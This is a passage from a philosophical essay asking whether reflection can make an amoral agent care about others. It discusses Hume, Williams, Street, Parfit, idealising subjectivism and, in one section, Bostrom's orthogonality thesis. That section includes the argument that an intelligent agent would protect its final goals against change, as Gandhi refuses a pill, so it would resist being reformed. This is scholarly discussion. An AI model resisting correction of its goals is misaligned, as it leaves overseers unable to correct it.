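Campolo says he takes the fourth step for granted. Without it, he has described how an agent could become reflective, but not how it could become good. The moss-cataloguer could conclude that cataloguing is most worth doing and then prefer that hunger and habit not distract him from it, and the cruel Patrick could do the same with cruelty.

The bread example also depends on the starting numbers. Sharing seemed worth 4 to the wanton before it did any extra thinking, so it already gave the stranger's hunger some weight. A neutral agent might start with (0, 0, 1), which makes the totals (6, 1, 4). To make it share, reasoning would have to raise the starting value of sharing from 0 to above 5. The model shows what would happen if reasoning did this, but not how reasoning could do it.

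Campolo argued in 2025 that any conscious agent would act morally if it knew enough. An agent that can feel good and bad learns from experience that extreme suffering seems important, and it can work out that others suffer too. He asks readers to imagine a button. In the first version, you will soon suffer terribly unless you press it. In the second, a stranger will suffer instead, and you will feel no guilt or pity whatever you do. He expects most people to press the button both times. Since they aren't in pain when they decide, and pity plays no part, he thinks the same kind of reasoning leads them to press it in both cases.

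Most people would probably press the button both for themselves and for a stranger, but they already care a little about strangers. Someone can want a stranger not to suffer without expecting to feel anything about it, just as he can want his children to do well after his death. The cataloguer would press the button for himself but might not bother for the stranger, even if he understood perfectly well that her pain would be like his.

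Campolo has another argument for an agent who suspects that nothing matters. Suppose the agent gives some small probability p to the view that suffering matters, and that pressing the button is better by an amount d if that view is true. If nothing matters, pressing is neither better nor worse. The expected gain from pressing is therefore p × d, which is more than zero however small p is.

This argument works only if the agent has no other view to consider. If it gives probability q to the view that interrupting its work would be worse by an amount c, the expected gain is pd − qc, which may be negative. Campolo replies that the view that experience matters is more plausible than the view that, say, grains of sand do, because so many human traditions treat good and bad experiences as important. But the agent also has to want to do what matters, whatever that turns out to be. The cataloguer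 could accept the calculation and still be no more inclined to press the button.

Campolo calls the 2025 argument speculative and admits that some agents might understand ethics without caring about it. In a comment on his earlier post *Free agents* (2023), which describes agents that revise their values by reasoning, one reader recalled stories of attempts to teach sociopaths to care about others. In these stories, the sociopaths came to understand other people's values better and used that knowledge to manipulate them. In 2025 Campolo answered this kind of objection by asking what the most immoral person imaginable would do after a week of living through the worst experiences any human being has ever had. The week would surely change almost anyone, but it might do so by breaking them, and people can come out of terrible suffering kinder or more vicious.

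The same reader thought an agent's initial values were central and that *Free agents* gave them too little attention. Campolo replied that he expected some convergence between agents but didn't know how much. Another reader asked what such an agent should treat as evidence about values. Its upbringing may be the best evidence it has if moral truths depend on culture, but can only mislead it if they don't. Campolo had also pointed to moral progress in human history. Readers answered that people tend to see any trend towards their own values as progress, and that agreement, like the popularity of jeans and Coca-Cola, may only reflect the spread of one culture.

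Campolo wants to settle such questions by experiment and has since tried part of his procedure on a language model. For now, the main difficulty for his account is that general reasoning can make an agent better at finding out what it values without making it care about others.

### Wanting to be good and caring about people

Even if the fourth step is correct, the agent may not care about people in the ordinary sense. It helps the stranger because it has concluded, by reliable reasoning, that helping is most worth doing, and it would stop if it concluded otherwise. Michael Smith's complaint about making a fetish of morality seems to apply. He compared the fetishist to the man in Williams's example who saves his drowning wife only after reflecting that morality permits it, when she might have hoped he would simply think of her.

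In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) argues that a person deserves praise for acting well if he acts for the reasons that make the action right, whether or not he thinks of them as moral reasons. She imagines an extremist called Ron, who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. Ron would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but he doesn't, because he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing, but for a reason that has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong, and he would see nothing wrong with killing someone who wasn't Jewish.

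Huckleberry Finn is the opposite case. He believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but when the chance comes he can't do it. He concludes he is a bad boy. In Arpaly's reading, he has come to see Jim as a person like himself during their time on the raft, though he never puts this into words. He therefore acts for a good reason while believing he is doing wrong.

Wanting to be good is different from caring about the people one helps, and a person can do either without the other. The wish to be good can also be shallow. Arpaly discusses Madame Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor after her first affair ends badly and loses interest in charity when she finds another lover. She seems "in love not so much with morality as with the romance of morality".

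Still, the wish to care about others can grow into concern for them. Arpaly considers a philanthropist who has to force himself to help, perhaps because he cares about others "just enough to wish he cared more". His help may be half-hearted, but she says it could be part of a serious effort to become a better person, and that the effort is praiseworthy in itself. This is close to Svavarsdóttir's reply to Smith, and to Kant's view that people come to love those they help.

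Arpaly also suggests how to tell whether the effort is working. People who care about something tend to have feelings about it, notice things that bear on it, and keep acting for its sake when this becomes difficult. If Patrick writes to a prisoner every month because he has resolved to be good, he may at first feel only that he has done his duty. Later he might notice that the man's handwriting has got worse and lie awake wondering why. He might go on writing through a winter when he is too miserable to care whether he is a good person, because by then he would be thinking about the man rather than his resolution.

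Huckleberry was already on the raft with Jim, so he didn't need a resolution. Someone who wants to be good can deliberately put himself in a similar position, and this may be the most useful result of that wish. The cataloguer has no such wish, so he would need some other reason to do it, such as cataloguing a rare moss on the prison wall.

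## The view that reflection leaves final aims unchanged

Each attempt so far to make the moss-cataloguer care about strangers has depended on a motive he doesn't have. David Hume would have expected this, because he thought reason could show a man how to get what he wants but could not, on its own, make him want anything. If Hume was right, the cataloguer could reflect for the rest of his life without making a mistake and still not care about the prisoners.

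The strongest version of this view is that reflection never changes anyone's final aims. A weaker version says that most amoral agents would stay amoral however much they reflected, and the weakest says only that some possible agent would. The best-known arguments support the weakest version, which is enough to refute moral rationalism but not to predict what would happen to Patrick.

### Hume on reason and motive

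In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume says that reasoning discovers either relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or causes and effects. Neither discovery moves a person to act unless they already want something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. If he didn't care about his debts, knowing the total wouldn't move him to pay them.

Hume also argues that reason can't oppose a desire directly. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but he thought a desire represents nothing. He says a man's anger no more refers to something else than his thirst or his being over five feet tall does. We can call a desire unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, as when a man fears a burglar who isn't there, or if we choose means that won't satisfy it. Without such a mistake, Hume says, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the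 destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to accept one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort. On his view, then, selfishness is no more reasonable than self-sacrifice.

Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, points out that Jonathan Haidt's research on moral intuition fits well with Hume's claim that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions." But Haidt describes how people usually reach moral judgments, while Hume was also describing what reason can do. Even if most people never reasoned about morality, someone who did might still reach a new aim by reasoning.

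Hume argues that some desires are so calm that people mistake them for reason. When Patrick leaves a party early because he has work in the morning, he seems to overrule his desires by reasoning. On Hume's view, he leaves because his calm wish to be fit for work is stronger than his livelier wish to stay.

The weakest part of Hume's argument is his claim that desires represent nothing. Someone who fears a dog seems to see it as dangerous, and someone who wants to finish a catalogue for its own sake may think it worth finishing. If wanting something involves a thought like this, the thought could be mistaken.

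### What Williams lets deliberation do

Bernard Williams defended a more generous version of Hume's view. In *Internal and external reasons*, he imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that contains petrol. The man thinks he has a reason to drink it, but he doesn't, because he wouldn't want to drink it if he knew what it was. Correcting a false belief is one part of a sound deliberative route, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a way of reasoning that builds on what a person already believes and cares about.

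Deliberation can do much more than find means. If Patrick wants two things, he can work out how to have one after the other, and if he can't have both, he can consider which matters more to him. He can make a vague aim definite, for example by deciding what would make an entertaining evening. He can also imagine in detail what he has been hoping for, and may then stop wanting it or find that he wants something new. Williams therefore allows that reflection can change a person's final aims, but he holds that any change has to start from something the person already cares about.

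His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family tell him that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams argues roughly as follows:

1. If Owen has a reason to enlist, it must be able to explain his enlisting.
2. Only something that motivates him can explain what he does on purpose.
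3. A reason unconnected with his present motives could therefore explain his enlisting only if he came to believe in it and so acquired a new motive.
4. He would have to come to believe in it by deliberating correctly, and not just because his family made a stirring speech.
5. But he has no motive from which such deliberation could start. If he had one, the reason would have been internal all along.

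Williams concludes that Owen's family may say things would be better if he enlisted, but that they are bluffing if they call him irrational. By the same argument, Virginia can correctly call Patrick selfish or cruel without being able to show that he has reasoned badly.

Most readers side with Owen, which helps Williams. If we replace the family's military honour with the prisoners' suffering, the argument is just as strong, but fewer people will want to accept its conclusion.

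A rationalist can reject the fifth step by saying that every agent has a suitable motive simply because he is an agent. Williams accepted that Kant's theory took this form and treated it as a limiting case of his own view. His argument therefore doesn't refute Gewirth or Korsgaard. They still have to show that such a motive exists, however, and the cataloguer could resist both of their attempts.

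Williams also left it vague how far deliberation can go, saying there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and ..." He thought this vagueness was appropriate, and it makes his conclusion less discouraging than it first appears. Suppose the cataloguer imagines a night in a cell, purely out of curiosity, and is surprised to find that he pities the man inside. Williams could count that as deliberation. He would only deny that a cataloguer who felt nothing must be making a mistake.

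### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Williams's conclusion is easier to assess if we consider an agent whose aims are as bad as possible. In a 1999 discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. Unlike the Roman emperor, he is never impulsive or confused, and none of his aims conflict. He knows exactly what his victims feel, since this helps him choose his methods.

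Gibbard can condemn this Caligula without accusing him of bad logic. Following G. E. Moore, he holds that two people could agree on every fact that science can establish and still disagree about what to do. The one who is wrong need not have misunderstood a word or made an invalid inference. Gibbard thinks a judgment about what someone ought to do is something like a plan. When Virginia judges that Caligula ought to stop torturing people, she is in effect planning not to torture anyone if she were in his position, while Caligula plans to continue. Their disagreement is real, but reasoning alone may not change either one's mind.

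In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a slightly painful one on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's pain will be just as real, that it will be his, and that when Tuesday comes he will mind it as much as anyone would.

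Williams would have to say that this man may have no reason to choose Wednesday. Harrison and Craig (1998), in *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)*, explain that he treated prudence as he treated justice. On his view, a person has a reason to give his distant future as much weight as tomorrow only if he happens to be psychologically disposed to do so. Many people who can accept that their reasons to care about strangers depend on their psychology find it hard to believe the same about their own agony.

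### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street accepts both results. Under what she calls Humean constructivism, an agent's reasons are whatever follows from its own evaluative standpoint. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, under which something is a reason for an agent A if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons."

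For Street, valuing is more complicated than a simple desire, such as wanting a doughnut. *Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden 2018) quotes her example of a woman who sees the fact that a friend lent her a car two months ago as a reason to do the friend a favour. On her view, a standpoint is a whole network of judgments like this one.

Street gets her standards of scrutiny from what it takes to make judgments about reasons. Suppose a woman says that she must get to Rome at once and knows that flying is the only way, but insists that she has no reason to fly. Street thinks that if the woman has all this clearly in mind, she can't really be judging that she must get to Rome. If she doesn't know that flying is the only way, she still has a reason to fly, because her judgment about Rome commits her to it.

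Judgments can also conflict without the agent noticing. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, gives the example of Beth, who thinks she should eat the bowl of chili in front of her and also thinks she should live a long and healthy life. The chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street says the more deeply held judgment takes priority, meaning the one Beth holds more strongly and that is more central to everything else she values. So Beth has conclusive reason not to eat the chili.

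By the same test, if Patrick's indifference to strangers is a shallow habit and he cares deeply about fairness, he already has a reason to help, whatever he told Virginia. But cruelty is Caligula's deepest value, so on Street's theory, as Guardo says, he has conclusive reason to torture people for fun. Street adds that we can still call him immoral, and we have plenty of reason to stop him.

The handout objects that Street's theory relies on more than an analysis of valuing. Suppose Virginia judges that Patrick must visit the prison, and the bus is the only way to get there. Her judgment commits her to thinking that he has a reason to take the bus, but it doesn't give him one. So why should Patrick's judgments about himself create reasons for him? Street answers that we are asking about his reasons, and that his deepest values are, in an important sense, who he is. The handout replies that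 this is itself a claim about what people have reason to do, which someone could reasonably reject. The objection is fair, and it means Street hasn't proved that Caligula is right about his reasons, but it doesn't show that he is inconsistent.

### Are some aims mistaken in themselves?

Street begins her defence of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays by asking what he would be like. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two possibilities she considers. If he starts caring about the pain once Tuesday begins, he is at war with himself, because he plans all week to put the pain on Tuesday and then tries on Tuesday to undo the plan. If he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday, he may be more like a monk walking calmly over hot coals, who feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the usual way. Choosing Tuesday then no longer seems so foolish.

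The blog post replies with a test in which this calm man must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. On Tuesday he will believe that it is Wednesday, so he won't be able to detach himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but simply didn't suffer on them. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

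This is a good reply to the suggestion that the man is sensible once we get to know him. But Street can admit that the man is bizarre and still say that he makes no mistake by his own standards. The disagreement is then about whether there are any other standards.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argues that reasons can't depend only on desires. He thinks everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony. If reasons depended only on a person's informed and consistent desires, someone with no desire to avoid it would have no such reason. On this view, a person who doesn't care about what really matters is making a mistake, much like a person who ignores the evidence for a belief.

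Parfit's argument is most convincing when the agony is one's own and the exception is arbitrary. Another of his examples of arbitrariness is a man who cares a great deal about everyone within a mile of him and very little about anyone further away. He would give generously after a fire three-quarters of a mile away and ignore a fire half a mile beyond it. It is hard to see how that extra distance could matter. But the cataloguer distinguishes between his own pain and everyone else's, and many people who would laugh at the Tuesday rule think this difference is important.

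Even if Parfit is right that everyone's suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it, the cataloguer might not come to care. Parfit denied that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it. He can therefore say that Caligula has the strongest possible reason to stop but will never see this or never respond to it. His reply may defeat Street's theory of reasons without making reflection any more likely to reform a torturer.

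### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on artificial minds

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, made a similar claim about machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If his orthogonality thesis is right, we can infer almost nothing about a machine's final goal from its intelligence. A machine could be far cleverer than any human and have calculating more digits of pi as its only final goal.

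In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general," which makes the thesis much easier to accept. He allows that there may be objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understood them would be motivated to act on them. But a machine could be very good at planning and still lack whatever ability it needs to understand those facts. So the thesis doesn't rule out moral rationalism. It does count against Singer's suggestion that superintelligent beings might do the most good they can, unless skill at planning also brings skill at ethics.

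Bostrom also argues that most agents have a reason to protect their final aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, illustrates the point by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die and can see that he would kill them if he took the pill, so he refuses it. The cruel Patrick would likewise refuse a pill that made him kind, because he can see that it would lead to less suffering. This is probably the best argument that a clear-headed agent would resist becoming good.

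Bostrom mentions some exceptions. An agent might change its aims so that others who can detect them will trust it, which is close to Gauthier's reason for becoming a constrained maximiser. It might also have the final aim of becoming compassionate, like the Patrick who wishes he were different. The argument also applies only to changes an agent can foresee. Gandhi knows what the pill does, but a man who takes a prison job for the wages may not expect to become fond of the prisoners. A superintelligent machine would presumably foresee more of these changes, so it might be harder to reform by accident.

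In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky claims that no argument would persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and if one system responds to an argument by agreeing, someone could build another that responds by disagreeing. For example, if a machine signals agreement by setting a transistor to +3 volts, someone could modify a copy to set it to −3 volts instead. Yudkowsky adds that there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion possible minds that a trillion bits or fewer could specify, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

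Yudkowsky's claim that no argument would persuade every possible mind is true, but it applies to arithmetic as much as to morality. He accepts this, and says that some possible minds would reject even the simplest rules of logic. A rationalist can reply that he only hoped to persuade agents who reason well, and Yudkowsky's imagined machine with the grey man in it doesn't. To answer the rationalist, we need an agent that reasons well and still doesn't care about morality, so we have to return to the example of Caligula.

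Even if no single argument would move every mind, it also doesn't follow that some mind would be unmoved by every argument. One argument might move the selfish Patrick and a quite different one the man who loves his sister. We could build a machine that rejected every argument for caring about others, but if it did so regardless of their content, it would hardly be reflecting on them.

Although Street thought standpoints vary, she argued that constructivism itself follows from every possible one, because anyone who weighs the evidence about evolution has to accept it. Guardo disagrees, and imagines a woman called Shannon who usually believes what her evidence makes likely, but thinks she should not do so when the conclusion would make her severely depressed. Shannon is peculiar, but she still forms beliefs and reasons about them, and she need not accept the argument for constructivism. If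 Guardo is right, an eccentric can differ from us about what to believe as well as what to want.

### Possible agents and actual ones

Guardo isn't much troubled by people like Shannon, because the philosophers Street has to persuade do share her standards of evidence. Anyone who hopes that reflection will make people better can give the same reply. The example of Caligula shows that a coherent agent could stay cruel, but not that many agents would. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet most books in a library make sense, because people wrote them. Similarly, the minds we are likely to meet depend on how minds come to exist, so we can't learn much about them by counting possible minds.

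Gibbard suggests that people evolved to feel resentment and guilt, and also to control these feelings by talking and thinking about whether they are warranted. A man who is annoyed that someone took the piece of cake he wanted may become less annoyed when he reflects that the other person had as much right to it as he did. If most people are like this, they already have feelings that respond to thoughts about fairness.

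Walden thinks Street overlooks another part of what people start from. He imagines a man named Igor who arrives at a museum and joins the queue. Igor doesn't weigh the advantages of queuing or consider walking past everyone. He has absorbed a social norm that shapes what he notices and which options he considers, much as grammar shapes what people say. Walden argues that such norms may help determine what a person has reason to do, even though they are neither particular values nor requirements of reason as such. Patrick has presumably absorbed some of these norms, even if he says he doesn't care about strangers. But they won't always make him kinder. Igor's culture of honour, for example, leads him to challenge a man to a duel over an insult.

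The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about Williams's bank robber. He probably wants love, admiration and a place in society, as most people do, and if so, he can probably reason from those wants to not robbing banks. Because this argument depends on such wants, it doesn't work for Caligula, but it does make it unlikely that most people are in his position.

A machine need not have any of these motives. Its first aims depend on how people build and train it, and Bostrom suggests that it may be easier to give a machine a simple aim, such as calculating digits of pi, than a humane one. So the reply from actual agents is reassuring about Patrick, but it may or may not apply to machines.

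### Aims that are not yet settled

The cataloguer and Caligula know exactly what they want, and real agents seldom do. Steve Petersen builds on this in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), which is a reply to Bostrom. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can write out a complicated final goal in full, so a superintelligent machine would have to learn its goal.
2. While it is learning, it has to reason about what its goal is, by looking for the interpretation that best fits everything else it believes and wants.
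3. Such a machine could change over time, copy itself and design successors, so it would see that there is no sharp line between its own goals and those of other agents.
4. In making its goals fit together, it would therefore take other agents' goals into account, which is a kind of ethical reasoning.

The first two steps are plausible, and they are an objection to the view that an agent reflects only about means. Even the cataloguer's aim is less definite than it looks. He may have to decide whether to include a moss that grows only in a greenhouse, or one that died out last year. Williams would count this as deliberation too, since it resembles deciding what would make an entertaining evening.

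But the cataloguer can settle all these questions without giving any weight to strangers. Petersen needs the third step to bring other people in, and that step is doubtful. A machine might find it hard to say where it ends and its successor begins, yet easily tell itself apart from Virginia. Even if it couldn't, it might make everyone's goals fit together by changing other people's goals instead of its own.

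Reflection may also fail to settle a conflict between evenly matched values. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a diner who judges that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. Neither judgment is deeper than the other. On Street's theory they seem to cancel out, leaving her no reason to choose either dish, which is hard to believe. If Patrick were torn in this way between his comfort and the prisoners, his existing values would not settle which to prefer. He would have to choose, and could choose either.

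The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig also expects a superintelligence to revise its goals, because it would want a goal that made sense given what it understood about the world and itself. He thinks it would discover and act on objective norms if there are any. But he allows that if there are none, it might end up with values very different from ours, choose a goal arbitrarily, or do nothing.

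## What an idealised version of the agent would want

A man torn between his own comfort and the prisoners might ask what he would want if he knew more and had thought it through. Idealising subjectivists base a theory of value on this question. They think something is valuable for an agent if and only if, and because, he would favour it after some procedure of idealisation. The procedure might give him all the relevant facts, have him imagine them vividly, or remove the contradictions among his desires.

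A moral realist could agree that a fully informed Patrick would favour helping the prisoners, because he would then see that it was good. Idealising subjectivists reverse the explanation and think that helping is good for Patrick because the informed Patrick would favour it. If the informed Patrick would not favour it, then on their view he hasn't missed any further fact about its value.

The theory appeals to people who think that agents can be wrong about values but doubt that values exist independently of all minds. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want himself to drink water. So he is mistaken about what is good for him, and we can explain his mistake using only facts about his body and about what he would want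 if he knew those facts.

Lonnie is wrong only about means, since he wants to feel better all along. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who is drawn to idealising subjectivism but has written a long critique of it, gives examples in which people's aims may be mistaken too. A man is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but he would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. A woman feels passionately about a cause, but she would drop it if she realised she only wanted to impress a friend. If final aims can be mistaken in this way, Patrick's indifference to strangers could be a mistake by his own standards.

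### Observers, patients and advisers

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine any experience as vividly as if he were having it. He is also consistent and free of strong emotion, and he has no interests or attachments that favour one person over another. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory because it gives everyone the same subject to disagree about. When two people argue about an act, they are arguing about how such an observer would react. Firth therefore needs all ideal observers to agree. If two of them reacted differently to the same act, it would be neither right nor wrong on his definition.

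Firth's observer is impartial from the start and is not an improved version of Patrick. So Patrick can accept that the observer would approve of helping and still wonder what that has to do with him.

Richard Brandt started from the individual instead. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without a therapist's praise or blame. For example, a man who went hungry as a boy may be unable to part with money. His desire to hold on to it might fade if, whenever he felt it, he reminded himself how much he already has.

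Brandt didn't expect everyone to finish the psychotherapy with the same desires, but he argued that a rational person would choose to live under a moral code designed to promote everyone's welfare. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that the person would choose this code mainly because of the benevolence he already has, not because of the psychotherapy. If so, the psychotherapy would do little to lead a man with no benevolence to choose it.

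Railton turned the idealised self into an adviser because a fully informed person doesn't want everything that would be good for someone less informed. Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 give the example of a woman who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the actual person to want. Metapsychology's review of his collected essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, describes the account as relational, since different people's advisers may want different things for them. Railton defines moral rightness separately, by counting the interests of everyone affected equally. He can therefore say that Patrick does wrong by staying at home even if Patrick's own adviser would want him to.

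In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith describes a fully rational agent as one who has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, uses his imagination well, and makes his desires general and coherent. Like Firth, Smith also requires agreement: people have reasons only if all such agents would end up with the same desires. Without this condition, he says, a perfectly coherent desire could still be arbitrary, and morality would be relative to each person.

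*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) shows how much agreement Smith's view would require. Smith can allow for differences of taste, because a beer drinker and a wine drinker can both want to have wine in situations where they would prefer it. But people don't treat all their preferences this way. A man who hates cruelty wants not to be cruel even in situations where he would like to be. Some people feel the same way about dressing fashionably. Fully rational agents would therefore have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and share all their other ideals, including personal ones that have nothing to do with morality. If they disagreed, Smith would have to say that nobody has a reason to do anything. Sobel sees no confusion in the idea that one man's projects give him reasons that other people don't have. Smith has since given up the 1994 argument.

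### Clippy and the selfish man

Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a particular place in its software. If they gave Clippy every fact and far more intelligence, it would find better ways to make paperclips. Idealising subjectivists have to accept that paperclips are valuable relative to Clippy. They can learn this without idealising Clippy, by reading its aim in the program. If the moss-cataloguer's mind worked in the same way, his adviser would know exactly how the prisoners suffer but would still send him to look for moss.

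People's motives are usually more mixed. The selfish Patrick wants comfort and standing, but he may also wince when someone kicks a dog and hate to think of himself as a coward. Perhaps he avoids news of the prisons because it upsets him. He has no mental list that ranks these motives. An adviser who had pictured a winter in the cells as clearly as Patrick pictures his own bed might well want him to help. If so, the theory implies that helping was valuable for Patrick even when he told Virginia that he didn't care.

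But vivid knowledge can also dull sympathy. A medical student who faints at her first operation may feel nothing at her fiftieth. If Patrick repeatedly brought the cells to mind, as Brandt recommends, he might lose his pity instead of his greed. He would also have to imagine vividly what it would be like to lose his friends and position by helping. Being better informed would therefore not necessarily make him kinder.

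Even if the adviser would be kinder, he is only hypothetical. Patrick doesn't start to care just because he would care under other conditions. He has to do some of the imagining himself, or have some motive for following the adviser's wishes.

### Sobel's four objections

It is also hard to say what the adviser would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and crazy88 apply four of his paper's objections to extrapolated volition, meaning what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. They want to know whether an AI could use extrapolated volition as a guide.

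One objection is that the adviser would keep changing. Patrick's adviser might want one thing for him after a year of reflection and another after ten years. Picking one of those moments seems arbitrary, and anyone combining the adviser's different wants would have to decide how much each should count.

Another objection is that people can judge some lives only by living them, but living one life can make it impossible to experience another as a newcomer would. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of first kisses, since nobody who has had several can find out what it would be like to have had a different one first. The adviser might get round this by living one life, forgetting it, living the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it, and an adviser who also remembered being a monk would see gambling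 differently from someone who had only been a gambler.

Sobel also suspects that recovering so many memories could drive the adviser mad. We could insist on a sane adviser, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Patrick to speak for him would break down. Finally, an adviser used to a nearly perfect existence might think that Patrick would be better off dead, much as a healthy person might think she would be better off dead than living with a severe brain injury. Sobel allows that death is sometimes good for someone, but he worries that the contrast with the adviser's own life would distort its judgment.

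Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply by proposing a parliament, an idea they adapt from Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of Patrick, extrapolated from different times in his life and along different paths. Some of these versions would sit in the parliament, where they would vote and trade with one another. The parliament could reach decisions even when its members disagreed, and nobody would need to forget anything. Muehlhauser and crazy88 admit that this may not deal with the worry about advisers who think Patrick better off dead, that no member would have lived every life, and that if most paths led to madness, most members chosen at random would be mad. Yudkowsky suggested instead that the idealised judge could examine a model of each life without living it. This helps only if someone can judge a life without living it, which Sobel denies.

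The parliament also leaves open how many seats each kind of Patrick should get. Suppose the versions who have had a friend in prison all want him to help, and the others all want him to stay at home. If the first group has sixty seats and the second has forty, the parliament votes to help, but if the numbers are reversed, it votes against. So the theory can't tell us what is valuable for Patrick until someone has allocated the seats.

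Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that an AI could still use the result as evidence of what Patrick values, without treating it as the definition of what he values. This is a reasonable defence of the parliament as a practical tool, just as a thermometer is useful even if it is sometimes half a degree off. But a temperature exists whether or not anyone measures it, and idealising subjectivists deny that the value of helping exists in that way.

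### Why listen to the adviser?

Connie Rosati (1995) asks why a person should care what the adviser wants. She argues that whatever is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about, and the adviser may care about different things. In a review of the paper, Kurt Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand fully how this hurts them. If the woman has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

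The moss-cataloguer could say the same. Perhaps his adviser can't know what a prisoner's fear is like without some capacity for sympathy. But then the adviser cares because someone has added sympathy to the cataloguer's mind, and the cataloguer could not have acquired it by thinking. If the adviser can know what the fear is like without sympathising, as the cruel Patrick seems to, he may have no wish to help.

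Rosati also doubts that the adviser is possible. Someone choosing between a sympathetic life and a resolutely obtuse one is choosing what sort of person to be. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change personality so easily that he would have no settled character on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that Rosati might accept a more modest one, who knows everything the actual person is capable of knowing. Patrick could more easily recognise himself in that adviser, but if Patrick has no sympathy, the adviser won't have any either.

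Rosati also complains that the theory identifies people with their present motives, so it can't deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among those motives. This is a good answer for the Patrick who wishes he were different, because his adviser would share the wish. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's theory either has trouble giving the adviser's wishes any authority over the person or becomes circular.

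### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch, who invented the shmagent, asked in a 2005 paper why subjectivists idealise. A man who wants to know the time has reason to check his watch's battery, because a working watch is more likely to show the correct time. If the time were whatever his watch showed, he would have no such reason. Enoch thinks that idealising a person's desires likewise makes sense if desires track values that exist independently of them. If desires create value, he sees no reason to prefer improved desires to actual ones, except that the actual ones give answers nobody would accept.

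Sobel replies that idealisation gives the agent accurate information about her options, not about what is valuable. A company that wants to know which ice cream someone likes best might have her rinse her mouth between samples so that she tastes each flavour as it really is. The company can do this without assuming that there is a correct flavour for her to prefer. Similarly, a person who wants something only because he has a false picture of it does not, in a sense, want the thing itself. Sobel mentions a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, but the marriage she wants is an imagined one, because she doesn't know that they would make each other miserable.

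But an indifferent man can meet Sobel's condition and stay indifferent. Once Patrick has an accurate picture of the prisons, he is indifferent to them as they really are, and Sobel's argument gives no reason to also make him calmer, kinder or more consistent. Enoch continued to press his challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, though he had already conceded that it has less force against subjectivists who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value.

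### Which idealisation?

Carlsmith asks how to choose an idealisation procedure. Blows to the head and brainwashing can change what someone values, and nobody would call them idealisation, but it is hard to explain why they don't count without appealing to values. He considers three ways to choose.

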